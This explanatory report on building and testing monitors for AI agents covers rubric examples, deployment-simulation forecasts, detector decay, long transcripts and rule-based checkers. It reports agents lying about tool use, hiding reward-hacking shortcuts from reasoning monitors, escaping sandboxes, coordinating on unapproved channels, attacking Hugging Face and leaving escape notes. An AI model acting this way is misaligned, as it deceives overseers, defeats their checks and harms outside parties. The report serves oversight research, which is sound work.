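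Strong models can also misread a general rubric. *CompliBench* (2026) tested how well language models judge whether customer-service conversations follow written guidelines. The judges flagged acceptable conduct, sometimes by enforcing rules nobody had written, and missed violations that resembled what the guideline required. In airline conversations, for example, they accepted an agent that kept talking to a customer it should have transferred to a person. These errors aren't overfitting, and adding more incidents to the archive may not fix them.

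### Can a rubric's examples narrow it?

Monitor builders often add past incidents to a rubric as worked examples. These could clarify a general instruction but could also lead the model to look only for similar cases. Yang and colleagues tested the effect of adding a few labeled examples to a monitor's prompt.

| Model | Miss rate without examples | With examples | False alarm rate without examples | With examples |
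|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 18% | 32% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 11% | 36% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 22% | 41% | 35% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 30% | 39% | 29% |

For three of the four models, examples reduced one kind of error and increased the other. Only Qwen3-14B clearly improved, raising fewer false alarms without missing more violations. *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests whether language models can judge responses by human-rights principles, reports a similar pattern. Giving the judges four examples mostly changed how strict they were, and helped most with a judge that had been too lenient.

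A builder who sees more violations caught after adding examples should check the false alarm rate before concluding that the rubric has improved, because lowering the alarm threshold might have caught just as many.

These results don't settle whether examples narrow a rubric, because Yang and colleagues always showed the monitor examples of the kind of misbehavior it was about to judge. Even with these examples, DeepSeek-V3 missed more sycophancy (50%) than it did without them (33%), although its false alarm rate fell from 21% to 9%.

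A builder could test whether worked examples narrow a rubric by writing one version with them and one without, then running both on familiar violations and on a family of incidents that supplied none of the examples. The two versions need the same false alarm rate for a fair comparison. If the version with examples catches more of the familiar violations but fewer in the held-out family, the examples have narrowed the rubric.

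## What happens to these monitors when the model or its work changes?

Monitors tend to become less accurate as models and their work change, and a test that mixes old and new sessions hides this loss. The clearest measurements come from malware detection, where the loss was severe. OpenAI found that an archive of past failures was a poor guide to how a new model would behave, although the assumption that nothing would change was hard to improve on.

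### Four kinds of change

A check can miss violations when the work changes, even if the model stays the same. For example, a check that recognizes unauthorized deletions by their file commands will miss an agent that empties a mailbox without permission.

A monitor's precision changes when violations become more or less common, even if its miss rate and false alarm rate stay the same. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, reports that calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web, rose from 11 cases per 100,000 responses with GPT-5.2 to 35 with GPT-5.4. A monitor with a miss rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 0.1% would have had about 8% precision on GPT-5.2 and 22% on GPT-5.4. When a new model commits fewer violations, precision falls instead.

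A new model can also break the same rule in a different way. An older model might delete a failing test, while its successor keeps the test and writes code that returns the expected answers without computing them. A check for deleted tests would miss this, so its miss rate would rise even if both models did the same work and cheated equally often.

People can change what they allow a model to do. If a company starts letting agents merge their own code, a monitor trained on old transcripts in which such merges are labeled unauthorized will raise false alarms. Old and new results also can't be compared directly if the standard for judging them has changed. OpenAI had changed its graders, the language models that judge responses, since it first published results for GPT-5, so Williams and colleagues had to recompute those results before comparing them with later models. A builder can recompute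 old results only if the archive contains the transcripts as well as the labels.

### Can an archive predict how a new model will behave?

A new release can bring several of these changes at once. Williams and colleagues compared two ways of predicting the result. One was Challenging Prompts, an archive of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI runs new models on it and publishes the scores. The other was deployment simulation, which replays ordinary conversations:

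1. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next response.
3. A grader checks the response for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as hateful content or lying about the use of a tool.
4. The share of responses with each kind of misbehavior becomes the forecast. After the release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations to see whether the forecast was right.

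The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It left out business customers and conversations with attached files.

The archive covered only nine kinds of misbehavior, all involving disallowed content. With three changes of model, that gave 27 chances to predict whether the rate of one kind of misbehavior would rise or fall.

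| Size of the real change | Cases | Replay predicted the direction | Archive predicted the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 | 9 |

For the larger changes, the replay was right in every case where the archive was right, and in five more where the archive was wrong. For the smaller changes, neither did much better than chance.

Three of the archive's six errors on larger changes involved extremist content. Its prompts drew no such content from any of the four models, so the predicted change was zero each time. In real use, the rate rose, fell and rose again by factors of 2.5 to 18. Those rates were all below 5 per 100,000 responses, so some of the changes may be noise. But the results resemble the pesticide paradox, where old cases can no longer be used to distinguish between models once every model passes them.

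The replay could also reveal misbehavior that no archive contained. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only new kind of misalignment OpenAI knew of in this traffic. The researchers later found it by running their automated audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, so OpenAI could have known about it before release. But this is only one case, and the behavior was fairly common. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the method's limit at about one case in 200,000 messages, which is not sensitive enough to detect rare but catastrophic violations.

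### Assuming that nothing will change

A developer can also forecast a new model's behavior by assuming it will misbehave as often as the last one. Williams and colleagues registered a prediction that the replay would forecast better than this assumption for GPT-5.4, but the results didn't support it (p = 0.66). The replay gave the better forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, but its average score was slightly worse.

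The table shows some of its largest successes and failures, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Stating made-up facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The replay predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly, but it forecast that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, and the real rate was 21 times the forecast. A forecast of no change would have been off by a factor of about three.

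The replay beat the assumption of no change for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehavior whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the other 9. This is an advantage, because developers care most about large changes. But they don't know before a release which rates will change that much, so they can't use the replay for those and last year's figures for the rest.

The study gives weaker evidence that the replay predicts exact rates better than the archive does. The replay's predictions were closer for 6 of the 9 kinds of misbehavior the archive covers (p = 0.047), but the researchers don't treat this as confirmation because they corrected errors in the analysis after seeing the real results.

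### Old conversations or imperfect replay?

A forecast can fail because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations that people had really had with GPT-5.4. This gives three rates for each kind of misbehavior: $r_{\text{old}}$ from replaying older conversations, $r_{\text{new}}$ from replaying the new ones, and $r_{\text{real}}$ from real use. The total error is then a product:

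$$\frac{r_{\text{real}}}{r_{\text{old}}} = \frac{r_{\text{new}}}{r_{\text{old}}} \times \frac{r_{\text{real}}}{r_{\text{new}}}$$

The ratio $r_{\text{new}}/r_{\text{old}}$ is the error from using old conversations, and $r_{\text{real}}/r_{\text{new}}$ is the error from imperfect replay.

Imperfect replay caused most of the largest errors. With perfect replay, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so imperfect replay multiplied its error by at least 8. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated the replayed responses with different software from the live service, a mismatch they have since fixed.

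This is encouraging for anyone who wants to reuse old sessions, because it is easier to fix software than to predict what users will do. But the two models were only months apart, and people used them in similar ways. Williams and colleagues warn that the result doesn't show old conversations would still work after a model's abilities suddenly expand.

### How quickly do old sessions go out of date?

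The researchers sampled conversations from long periods, but later concluded that the most recent ones might have been better. For a typical kind of misbehavior, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, though the change of model mattered more for the kinds that varied most. OpenAI also adjusted its instructions to the models during these periods, so changes in what users asked can't fully explain the variation. A monitor's accuracy could drift for the same reasons, so a builder shouldn't wait for a new model before retesting the monitor.

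Much older conversations were still useful for forecasting. Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, when people were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. In 64% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which would misbehave less.

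WildChat did much worse on misbehavior connected with agents' work. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, looked separately at six such kinds, including lying about tools and claiming unfinished work was complete, and found errors about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations contained at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting, so the model rarely had a chance to misreport its work on a long task. New tasks therefore seem to be a bigger problem for an old archive than its age.

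### Replaying agents' work

Replay is harder when a model uses tools. The new model may run a command that nobody ran in the original session, so the archive has no result to return. Giving an untested model access to the real systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent.

OpenAI addressed this by having another language model write the tools' responses. The researchers tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which employees had used coding agents. They gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the project's code from that date, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to network services. GPT-5.4 then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when the simulating model had all of them, close to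 the 50% expected from guessing.

Replayed sessions are also harder to recognize as tests, which matters because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from a test, it classified at least 98.9% of those from conventional evaluations as tests, but only 5.1% of the replayed conversations and 5.4% of the real ones.

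### What this means for monitors

The OpenAI study shows how well developers can use evaluations to predict a new model's misbehavior, but it doesn't measure whether a monitor built for the old model still detects that misbehavior.

The study's design could hide a failing monitor, because the same graders produced both the forecasts and the "real" rates. Suppose a new model tells 200 lies per 100,000 responses, and half are too subtle for the grader to catch. The forecast and the measured rate would both be 100, so the forecast would look perfect.

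Still, the study suggests that an archive of failures shows what can go wrong but is a poor basis for estimating how many flags a monitor will raise after a release, and that recent ordinary sessions are much better for that. It also implies that a builder can replay those sessions with the new model before release, run the monitor on the results, and have people check both the flags and a sample of the sessions the monitor passed.

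The researchers' method of separating errors could also work for monitors. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of the old model's violations on its usual tasks, 30% of the new model's violations on the same tasks, and 12% of the old model's violations on new tasks. The main problem is then how the new model breaks the rules, so the builder should collect examples from that model instead of rewriting the monitor for new tasks.

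### How detectors decay

Malware detection offers a direct measurement of what happens to a detector over time. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. They trained classifiers on some of the apps and tested them on others. They scored the results with $F_1$, which combines precision $P$ and the miss rate $m$:

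$$F_1 = \frac{2P(1-m)}{P+(1-m)}$$

A perfect classifier scores 1. The researchers first split the apps at random, ignoring their dates, as most earlier studies had. Then they trained the same classifiers on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016.

| Classifier | Random split | Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid | 0.83 | 0.32 |

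Malware comes in families of similar programs, so random splits inflated the scores, as near-copies of an incident do. In real use, new families keep appearing after training ends.

Random splits can also lead a builder to choose the wrong detector. On random splits, DREBIN and a third classifier, based on deep learning, looked about equally good. On later apps, DREBIN was better for the first few months, but the deep learning classifier was better over the full two years. A team might reasonably choose DREBIN if it could retrain its detector every few months, but otherwise the deep learning classifier would be better.

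An unrealistically high share of malware can hide the decay completely. When Pendlebury and colleagues trained and tested MaMaDroid on data that were 90% malware, it scored 0.96 on the later apps, but flagging every app would have scored 0.95. With the same training data and a realistic 10% of malware in the test data, MaMaDroid scored 0.30.

Retraining helps somewhat, but an extended version of the study, also called *TESSERACT* (2024), found that retrained classifiers may still perform inconsistently over time.

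AI monitors might decay more slowly than these classifiers because most agents, unlike malware authors, aren't trying to avoid detection. DREBIN and MaMaDroid also rely on technical features of an app's code, such as which functions call which others, whereas a language model with a rubric can recognize an unauthorized payment even if the payment tool has a new name. But frequent model changes could speed up the decay, so the malware figures are better used as evidence that monitors may decay than as a prediction of how fast they will.

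### Splitting an archive by date

Pendlebury and colleagues set three conditions for a realistic test, and all of them apply to an incident archive. All the training data must predate the test data. In each test period, the harmful and harmless examples must come from the same dates. And the share of harmful examples in the test must match real use.

The condition about matching dates is easy to break. If a builder combines violations from last year's incident log with harmless sessions from this month's traffic, a classifier may learn only to recognize the older model. When the researchers made this kind of mistake on purpose, DREBIN scored 0.77 instead of 0.58, and MaMaDroid scored 0.65 instead of 0.32.

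For an AI monitor, the test would look like this:

1. Date each session by when it took place, not when someone discovered or published the violation, and record which model was involved.
2. Choose a cutoff, such as the release of a new model. Build the monitor and set its alarm threshold using only sessions from before that date.
3. Test it on later sessions, with separate results for each month.
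4. Report later violations of familiar kinds separately from new kinds.

When a monitor's performance declines, separate results for the kinds of violation already in the archive help explain why. If the monitor misses only new kinds, the archive lacks coverage. If it also starts missing familiar kinds, the model is probably breaking the same rules in different ways or in new settings.

Pendlebury and colleagues summarize the monthly results with the area under the performance curve. If $f_k$ is the score in month $k$ and there are $N$ months, then

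$$\text{AUT} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{f_k+f_{k+1}}{2}$$

A monitor that scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three successive months has an AUT of 0.7, the same as one that scores 0.7 every month. The monthly figures are worth keeping because they show the builder when the monitor needs an update.

Few companies will have enough violations to measure a monitor's miss rate reliably each month. With ten violations in a month, one more miss raises the rate by ten percentage points. Combining several months, or testing once for each new model, would be more informative.

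To test fairly how last year's rubric would have performed, the builder also needs last year's language model, because a newer one may have been trained on reports of the later incidents.

### Longer sessions

As agents take on longer tasks, monitors have to find violations among a much larger amount of harmless activity. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Paranoid Monitors* with an agent that reads a user's email and pays the user's debts to friends. They lengthened the transcripts from under 10,000 tokens to more than 50,000 by adding irrelevant searches of emails and files. Some transcripts contained a violation, and each of these had a harmless counterpart. The violations included a payment to an address with one letter changed and a large forbidden transfer split into several small ones.

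Seven Claude models rated the transcripts for suspicion from 1 to 5. In transcripts of more than 30,000 tokens, the monitors could give harmless sessions higher ratings than harmful ones. Above 50,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5's average ratings for harmful and harmless sessions became almost the same. Lowering the alarm threshold wouldn't help in that case, because it would add false alarms about as fast as it caught violations.

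The researchers got much better results by dividing the work between two models. One read the whole transcript and listed the relevant facts, such as who was supposed to be paid and who was actually paid. The other judged only that list. For most of the violations, the difference in ratings for Sonnet 4.5 stayed above 1.5 points even in the longest transcripts.

The new method had an advantage in that comparison, though. The researchers gave its model separate instructions for extracting facts about each type of violation. The ordinary monitor had only a general prompt, which said that actions without explicit authorization were not suspicious. This may be why it did poorly at all lengths on violations of the user's restrictions. The models were also at least a generation old by late 2026.

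Longer sessions hurt some monitors but not others. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven models on sessions of 2 to 64 turns. When the models could compare a pair of sessions and had a written rule to apply, five did as well or better on longer sessions, by up to 9 percentage points. The other two, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B, lost up to 39 points and were barely better than chance on the longest sessions. Nothing in the short-session results indicated which models would fail. A builder whose archive contains mostly short incidents therefore has to test the monitor on long sessions too, for example by inserting old violations into long harmless transcripts.

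### When a check changes the model

Developers can also cause a shift by using a check in training. If training penalizes whatever the check flags, the model can learn either to stop committing the violation or to commit it in ways the check misses, and the number of flags falls in both cases.

Google ran into this problem when it mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts, a form of reward hacking, to a model's written reasoning during training (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), says that the model's use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61% during training, but features of its solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

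A monitor that read only the model's reasoning would have missed 36% of shortcuts, up from 11%, even if it caught every one the model mentioned. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, from 100 to 126 for example, the number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46. Meanwhile, a team that tracked the model's vocabulary would have seen what looked like a large improvement.

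In a similar Google run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although the run and the evidence were both small, and the run wasn't part of any production model. Google cites the accident to show why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

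The loss of honest reasoning would affect some checks more than others. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the models' reasoning from their grader, the average error for misaligned behavior rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But for concealed uncertainty, where a model presents a guess as a fact, the error roughly tripled. A grader can often detect from the actions alone that an agent used a browser as a calculator, but it may need the reasoning to detect that the agent was unsure.

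Developers who want to train on past violations can reduce the risk by penalizing only the model's actions, not its reasoning. They should also keep at least one monitor and some of the incidents out of training. If the check used in training flags less but the separate monitor finds as many violations as before, the model has probably learned to avoid the check.

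## When is it better to start from anticipated threats or written rules?

Written rules are the better starting point when someone can state exactly what an agent may do. Anticipated threats are better when a single failure would do too much harm to wait for one and learn from it. Neither requires an archive, so a company can use both from the day it deploys an agent. Past violations are more useful for catching the common ways agents overstep, which are hard to describe in advance.

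### The case for learning from incidents

OpenAI concluded from its long-running model that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior." The company therefore recommends giving a new model to a few users, watching it closely and turning whatever goes wrong into new tests. It also argues that tests are most useful when their tasks resemble real ones in kind and length, as tests based on incidents naturally do.

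This is a good argument, but it applies to archives too. An archive is also fixed until the next incident, and a check based on the GitHub posting couldn't have caught that posting, so something broader had to catch it first. OpenAI's experience therefore supports continuous monitoring more strongly than it supports building checks only from incidents.

In July 2026, METR called on companies to learn more from each incident by logging incidents systematically and investigating the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. According to The Decoder, investigators would establish how the agents' reasoning developed, whether copies of a model colluded, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would also try to trace the behavior to its origin in training and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would remove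 the cause.

A full investigation would require far more access than a transcript provides and could take weeks or months. METR wants investigators to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. Ideally, they would also retrain a model without some of the data to see whether the behavior disappears.

METR's president told the U.S. Senate that policymakers need "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Other industries have long collected this kind of information. Ezell and colleagues point to aviation and healthcare, where formal systems collect reports of near misses as well as accidents so that investigators can study single cases and look for patterns across many.

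METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how investigating a violation can lead to additional checks. It examines the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents had coordinated for several days on an unapproved shared message board. A builder who knew only about the break-in might write a check for attacks on outside systems. A builder who also knew about the message board could add a check for agents communicating through unapproved channels, which could flag them before any attack begins.

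The investigation depended on OpenAI's cooperation, though. Two critics quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, object that everyone known to have examined the incident had the company's consent. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, as the National Transportation Safety Board can after plane crashes.

### Does fixing one problem at a time store up trouble?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, praised OpenAI in July 2026 for pausing its long-running model and publishing what had happened. But he argued that the company had mostly got better at catching the model's attempts to get around restrictions, without removing its motivation to try. He writes that developers who only patch each new symptom are "sitting on a time bomb," but he accepts that learning from incidents can work if developers use them to find the underlying problem.

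The number of violations a monitor misses depends on how many are attempted, as well as on its miss rate. Suppose agents try to get around a restriction 1,000 times a month and a monitor misses 1% of the attempts. About ten a month will get through. If developers fix the cause and attempts fall to ten a month, the same monitor will miss about one every ten months. A more capable model may also find methods that the monitor misses much more often.

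OpenAI tried to address one cause by training the model to remember instructions better. Mowshowitz doubts that forgetting was the main problem and thinks the model's goals were overriding its instructions. The GitHub incident gives his view some support, because forgetting the instruction about Slack wouldn't explain why the model spent an hour defeating a sandbox that was still blocking it. But Anthropic found that a reminder about permitted systems lost much of its effect on one of its models within three turns, so memory probably matters too. OpenAI hasn't published enough to show how much each contributed.

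The objection is stronger against relying on a monitor than against building one from incidents, because a monitor based on an anticipated threat would also leave the agent's motivation unchanged. Researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack believe better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). METR's proposal partly answers Mowshowitz, because its investigators would look for causes and test whether the planned fixes address them.

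### Failures with no precedent

The main argument for starting from threats is that the worst failure may be one that has never happened, and a company that waits for it to happen before writing a check might act too late.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two examples of threats that could occur inside an AI company before it releases a model. A misaligned model might start a rogue deployment, in which agents run on the company's computers without permission, or corrupt the training of its successor. An archive of customer complaints would contain nothing about either threat.

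People foresaw some dangers long before there were any cases to record. Apollo's chief executive told the Senate that before large language models, worries about AI systems secretly working against people were "confined to thought experiments" (Hobbhahn, 2026, *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*). *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the think tank IAPS, cites media reports that OpenAI had been warned that its training approach could lead to incidents of this kind.

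However, a correct warning may be too general to use as a check. Mowshowitz writes that none of the long-running model's behavior was really unexpected, since people had long predicted that capable systems would get around restrictions to finish a task. OpenAI's evaluations still missed it because the company didn't have a test in which a website's instructions conflicted with the user's and the model had hours to look for a workaround.

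METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, is a more detailed example of starting from a threat. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR assessed the risk of rogue deployments by asking whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start one. METR concluded that agents had all three for "minimal" rogue deployments at the four companies it studied: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic.

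Builders can use this reasoning to decide what to monitor. If a rogue deployment requires credentials and computing power, a monitor can check for agents that acquire either without permission. Someone can then test the monitor by playing the agent. METR placed a staff member inside Anthropic to do this for three weeks, and later repeated the exercise at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. According to METR, the testers found new vulnerabilities in both companies' monitoring systems without waiting for an agent to exploit them.

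It is much harder to say how likely a threat is. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that researchers have "no settled methods" for determining whether more capable AI systems would try to escape human control. Companies publish results from alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether a model has become safer or has only learned to do well on the tests. A team that starts from threats therefore has to rely heavily on judgment, and it can always imagine more threats than it has time to address.

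### What a clean record can show

A long record without a catastrophe seems like good evidence that none will happen. Statisticians use a simple formula, called the rule of three, to work out how good. If each session has a chance $p$ of causing a catastrophe and the sessions are independent, the chance of seeing none in $n$ sessions is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the record doesn't exclude at 95% confidence:

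$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 100,000 sessions without a catastrophe, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a billion sessions would lead to 30,000 catastrophes. The true rate may be far lower or even zero, but a company would need about three billion sessions without a catastrophe to show from the record alone that a billion sessions would cause no more than one on average.

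Real violations can be so rare that a company searching its records finds none. TechFeed reports that Anthropic's first search of its cybersecurity tests found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 4 in 100,000. At that rate, a company that had examined only 10,000 runs would have had about a 65% chance of finding nothing. The chance would be higher still because several of the six runs belonged to the same incident. The break-ins happened in tests of hacking skills that had accidentally reached the real internet, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary use.

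The rule also assumes that someone would notice the event. If a monitor misses a share $m$ of such events, the limit rises to about

$$\frac{3}{n(1-m)}$$

A monitor that misses 90% of violations therefore raises the limit tenfold. Everyone would notice a large enough catastrophe, but not necessarily the steps that led to it. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that some of Claude's break-ins happened as early as April 2026. Anthropic didn't discover them until the summer, so its record looked clean until then.

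A clean record is less reassuring when the possible loss is larger. Suppose a company has seen 100,000 sessions without a particular violation. The highest violation rate that fits this record is about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a violation that costs $1,000 would cause an average loss of 3 cents per session, while one that costs $1 billion would cause an average loss of $30,000 per session. The company can reasonably stop worrying about the small loss, but it needs other evidence about the large one.

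That evidence could come from tests in which someone deliberately creates the dangerous situation, or from showing that the agent lacks the access it would need. The rule of three doesn't show that any particular threat is likely, so it isn't a reason to prioritize every imaginable disaster.

### Checking conduct against written rules

A company can turn a written rule into a monitoring check before anyone has broken the rule. For example, if an agent's instructions require it to validate an archive of files before deleting the originals, a monitor can enforce that from the agent's first day.

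Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, built a monitor of this kind for agents that use skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools for particular jobs. It works in four steps:

1. VIGIL converts the agent's tool calls into a standard list of events, so that reading a file counts as the same event whichever command the agent uses.
2. A language model translates the written rules into formal statements, using only actions and names that appear in the session.
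3. A logic solver, which is a program that tests whether statements can all be true together, compares the events with each rule.
4. If the agent's next action would break a rule, VIGIL blocks it and identifies the action responsible.

In simplified form, the rule about deleting originals becomes

$$\Box\big(\text{delete}(x) \Rightarrow \Diamond^{-}\,\text{validate}(x)\big)$$

The box means "always" and the diamond with a minus sign means "at some earlier point". Whenever the agent deletes $x$, it must already have validated $x$. Validating a different file doesn't count, because $x$ is the same file in both places.

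The researchers tested VIGIL on 152 labeled sessions, 72 of which contained a violation. They compared it with AgentSpec and Progent, which judge each action as the agent proposes it, and with Claude Opus 4.6, which judged each session as a whole. All four worked from the same written rules.

| Monitor | Violations flagged (of 72) | Harmless sessions flagged (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 (96%) | 8 (10%) |
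| Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | 48 (67%) | 5 (6%) |
| Progent | 40 (56%) | 47 (59%) |
| AgentSpec | 34 (47%) | 12 (15%) |

VIGIL's precision was 89.6%. It caught far more violations than the language model did, but raised slightly more false alarms. Its advantage seems to come from rules about the order of events. On AgentDojo, a set of tests in which most violations are visible in a single action, VIGIL and the language model performed almost equally well.

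Violations made up 47% of the test sessions. If the share were 1%, the same error rates would give a precision of about 9%.

Li and colleagues also ran VIGIL on 216 other sessions that used published skills from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks. The researchers confirmed 34 of its 44 alerts as violations. In one session, the Databricks instructions required the agent to stop if a command-line tool was out of date, but the agent continued even though its version check didn't return the required result. These results show that VIGIL can find real violations without an archive, but they don't give a miss rate, because the researchers report only what the alerts turned up.

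### What written rules leave out

The labeled test favored VIGIL because Li and colleagues excluded sessions in which the rule was ambiguous or the agent had merely done poor work. They kept a violation only if they could identify both the rule and the events that broke it. Many violations in incident archives aren't so clear. When a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", the monitor has to identify which branches the user meant, which a logic solver can't do.

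Translating a rule can also change it. One set of instructions restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the language model left out the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged an agent that had rescheduled a single event. VIGIL missed a violation in another session, where an agent ran a script that created an archive and immediately deleted the original file, because both actions happened inside the script and did not appear as tool calls.

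Even with a precise rule, a monitor needs accurate facts to apply it correctly. Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, turned four principles of European privacy law, including the requirement for consent, into formal checks. If a user tells the agent "I already consented to marketing yesterday", their monitor doesn't count that as consent, because it accepts only a record from the application's consent form. The monitor stopped every attack in their tests when it correctly identified the personal data. When the researchers introduced a 10% error rate into that step, up to 12% of attacks succeeded and up to 16% of harmless cases raised false alarms. The system also can't check duties that fall on the organization, such as reporting a data breach.

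The biggest limitation of written rules is that someone has to think of them. Anthropic's instructions to the model that sent the false police tip didn't prohibit submitting forms in general. Li and colleagues found a similar gap in a set of NVIDIA skills, which set no limit on how often an agent could retry a failed job. An agent kept resubmitting work to expensive processors, and NVIDIA acknowledged the problem. A monitor that enforced only NVIDIA's instructions would not have flagged the resubmissions.

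### Flagging whatever is unusual

Anomaly detection doesn't need a list of violations, threats or rules. The monitor learns what ordinary sessions look like and flags those that differ most. It could catch behavior that nobody has recorded or imagined, such as when the agent began writing prompt injections after hundreds of requests for the time.

A monitor that flags unusual sessions is likely to produce mostly false alarms, because most unusual sessions are harmless. A new model or a new kind of task would make many more sessions look unusual.

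Public reports of agents' behavior include both oddities that look harmless and clearer problems. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists agents that may have been searching historical newspapers in an unfamiliar way, which isn't obviously a violation. Another entry describes agents that tried to get past website restrictions while taking public tests. Both are unusual, so a reviewer couldn't tell which matters more from a measure of strangeness alone.

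An anomaly detector can also miss common violations. If agents often delete more than the user asked them to, the detector will learn that such deletions are normal. Anomaly detection is therefore better suited to choosing extra sessions for people to read than to blocking actions automatically.

### Where the approaches disagree

Supporters of these approaches agree more than they seem to. OpenAI doesn't claim that past incidents reveal every danger, and Mowshowitz values early warnings. Supporters disagree mostly about how bad an unprecedented failure could be, whether smaller incidents would warn of it, and how many false alarms reviewers can handle.

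People who start from anticipated threats often estimate severity by extrapolating from past incidents. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, notes that about a thousand agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. He expects groups hundreds of times larger if the big AI companies automate their research, and guesses there is about a 50% chance that this will happen by the end of 2028. A company that finds this forecast plausible has good reason to prepare for failures much worse than any in its archive.

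Some evidence suggests that smaller incidents do give warning. IAPS describes an earlier case in which Claude broke out of a sandbox because a simulated user had told it to, but didn't attack anyone outside. CNAS (2026), another think tank, quotes an OpenAI employee who told TIME after the Hugging Face attack that "related incidents have been happening for a while." It also cites a Reuters report that an OpenAI agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's restrictions.

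These examples are easier to recognize as warnings in hindsight. Without a count of similar small incidents that led to nothing, they can't show how reliably small incidents predict large ones. Warnings also help only the people who hear about them, and *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* argues that outsiders learned of OpenAI's severe internal failures only because its agents attacked another company.

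The warnings could also become less frequent as agents improve. Mowshowitz observes that agents have mostly been escaping from sandboxes to finish a task and report the result, which makes the escape easy to notice. An agent trying to stay hidden wouldn't reveal itself this way. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems could cover up misbehavior, and argued that companies should protect their logging and monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure. If agents learn to hide, a drop in detected incidents would no longer be reassuring, and checks based on anticipated threats would become more important.

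Review time limits how many threats a company can monitor. Suppose it runs 100,000 sessions a day and its reviewers can read 200 flags a day. Twenty threat checks, each with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, would produce about 2,000 false alarms a day. Lowering each rate to about 0.01% would reduce that to 200, but reviewers would have no time for flags from any other check. A company can accept more false alarms if a second model reviews them at low cost, but that model may dismiss real violations.

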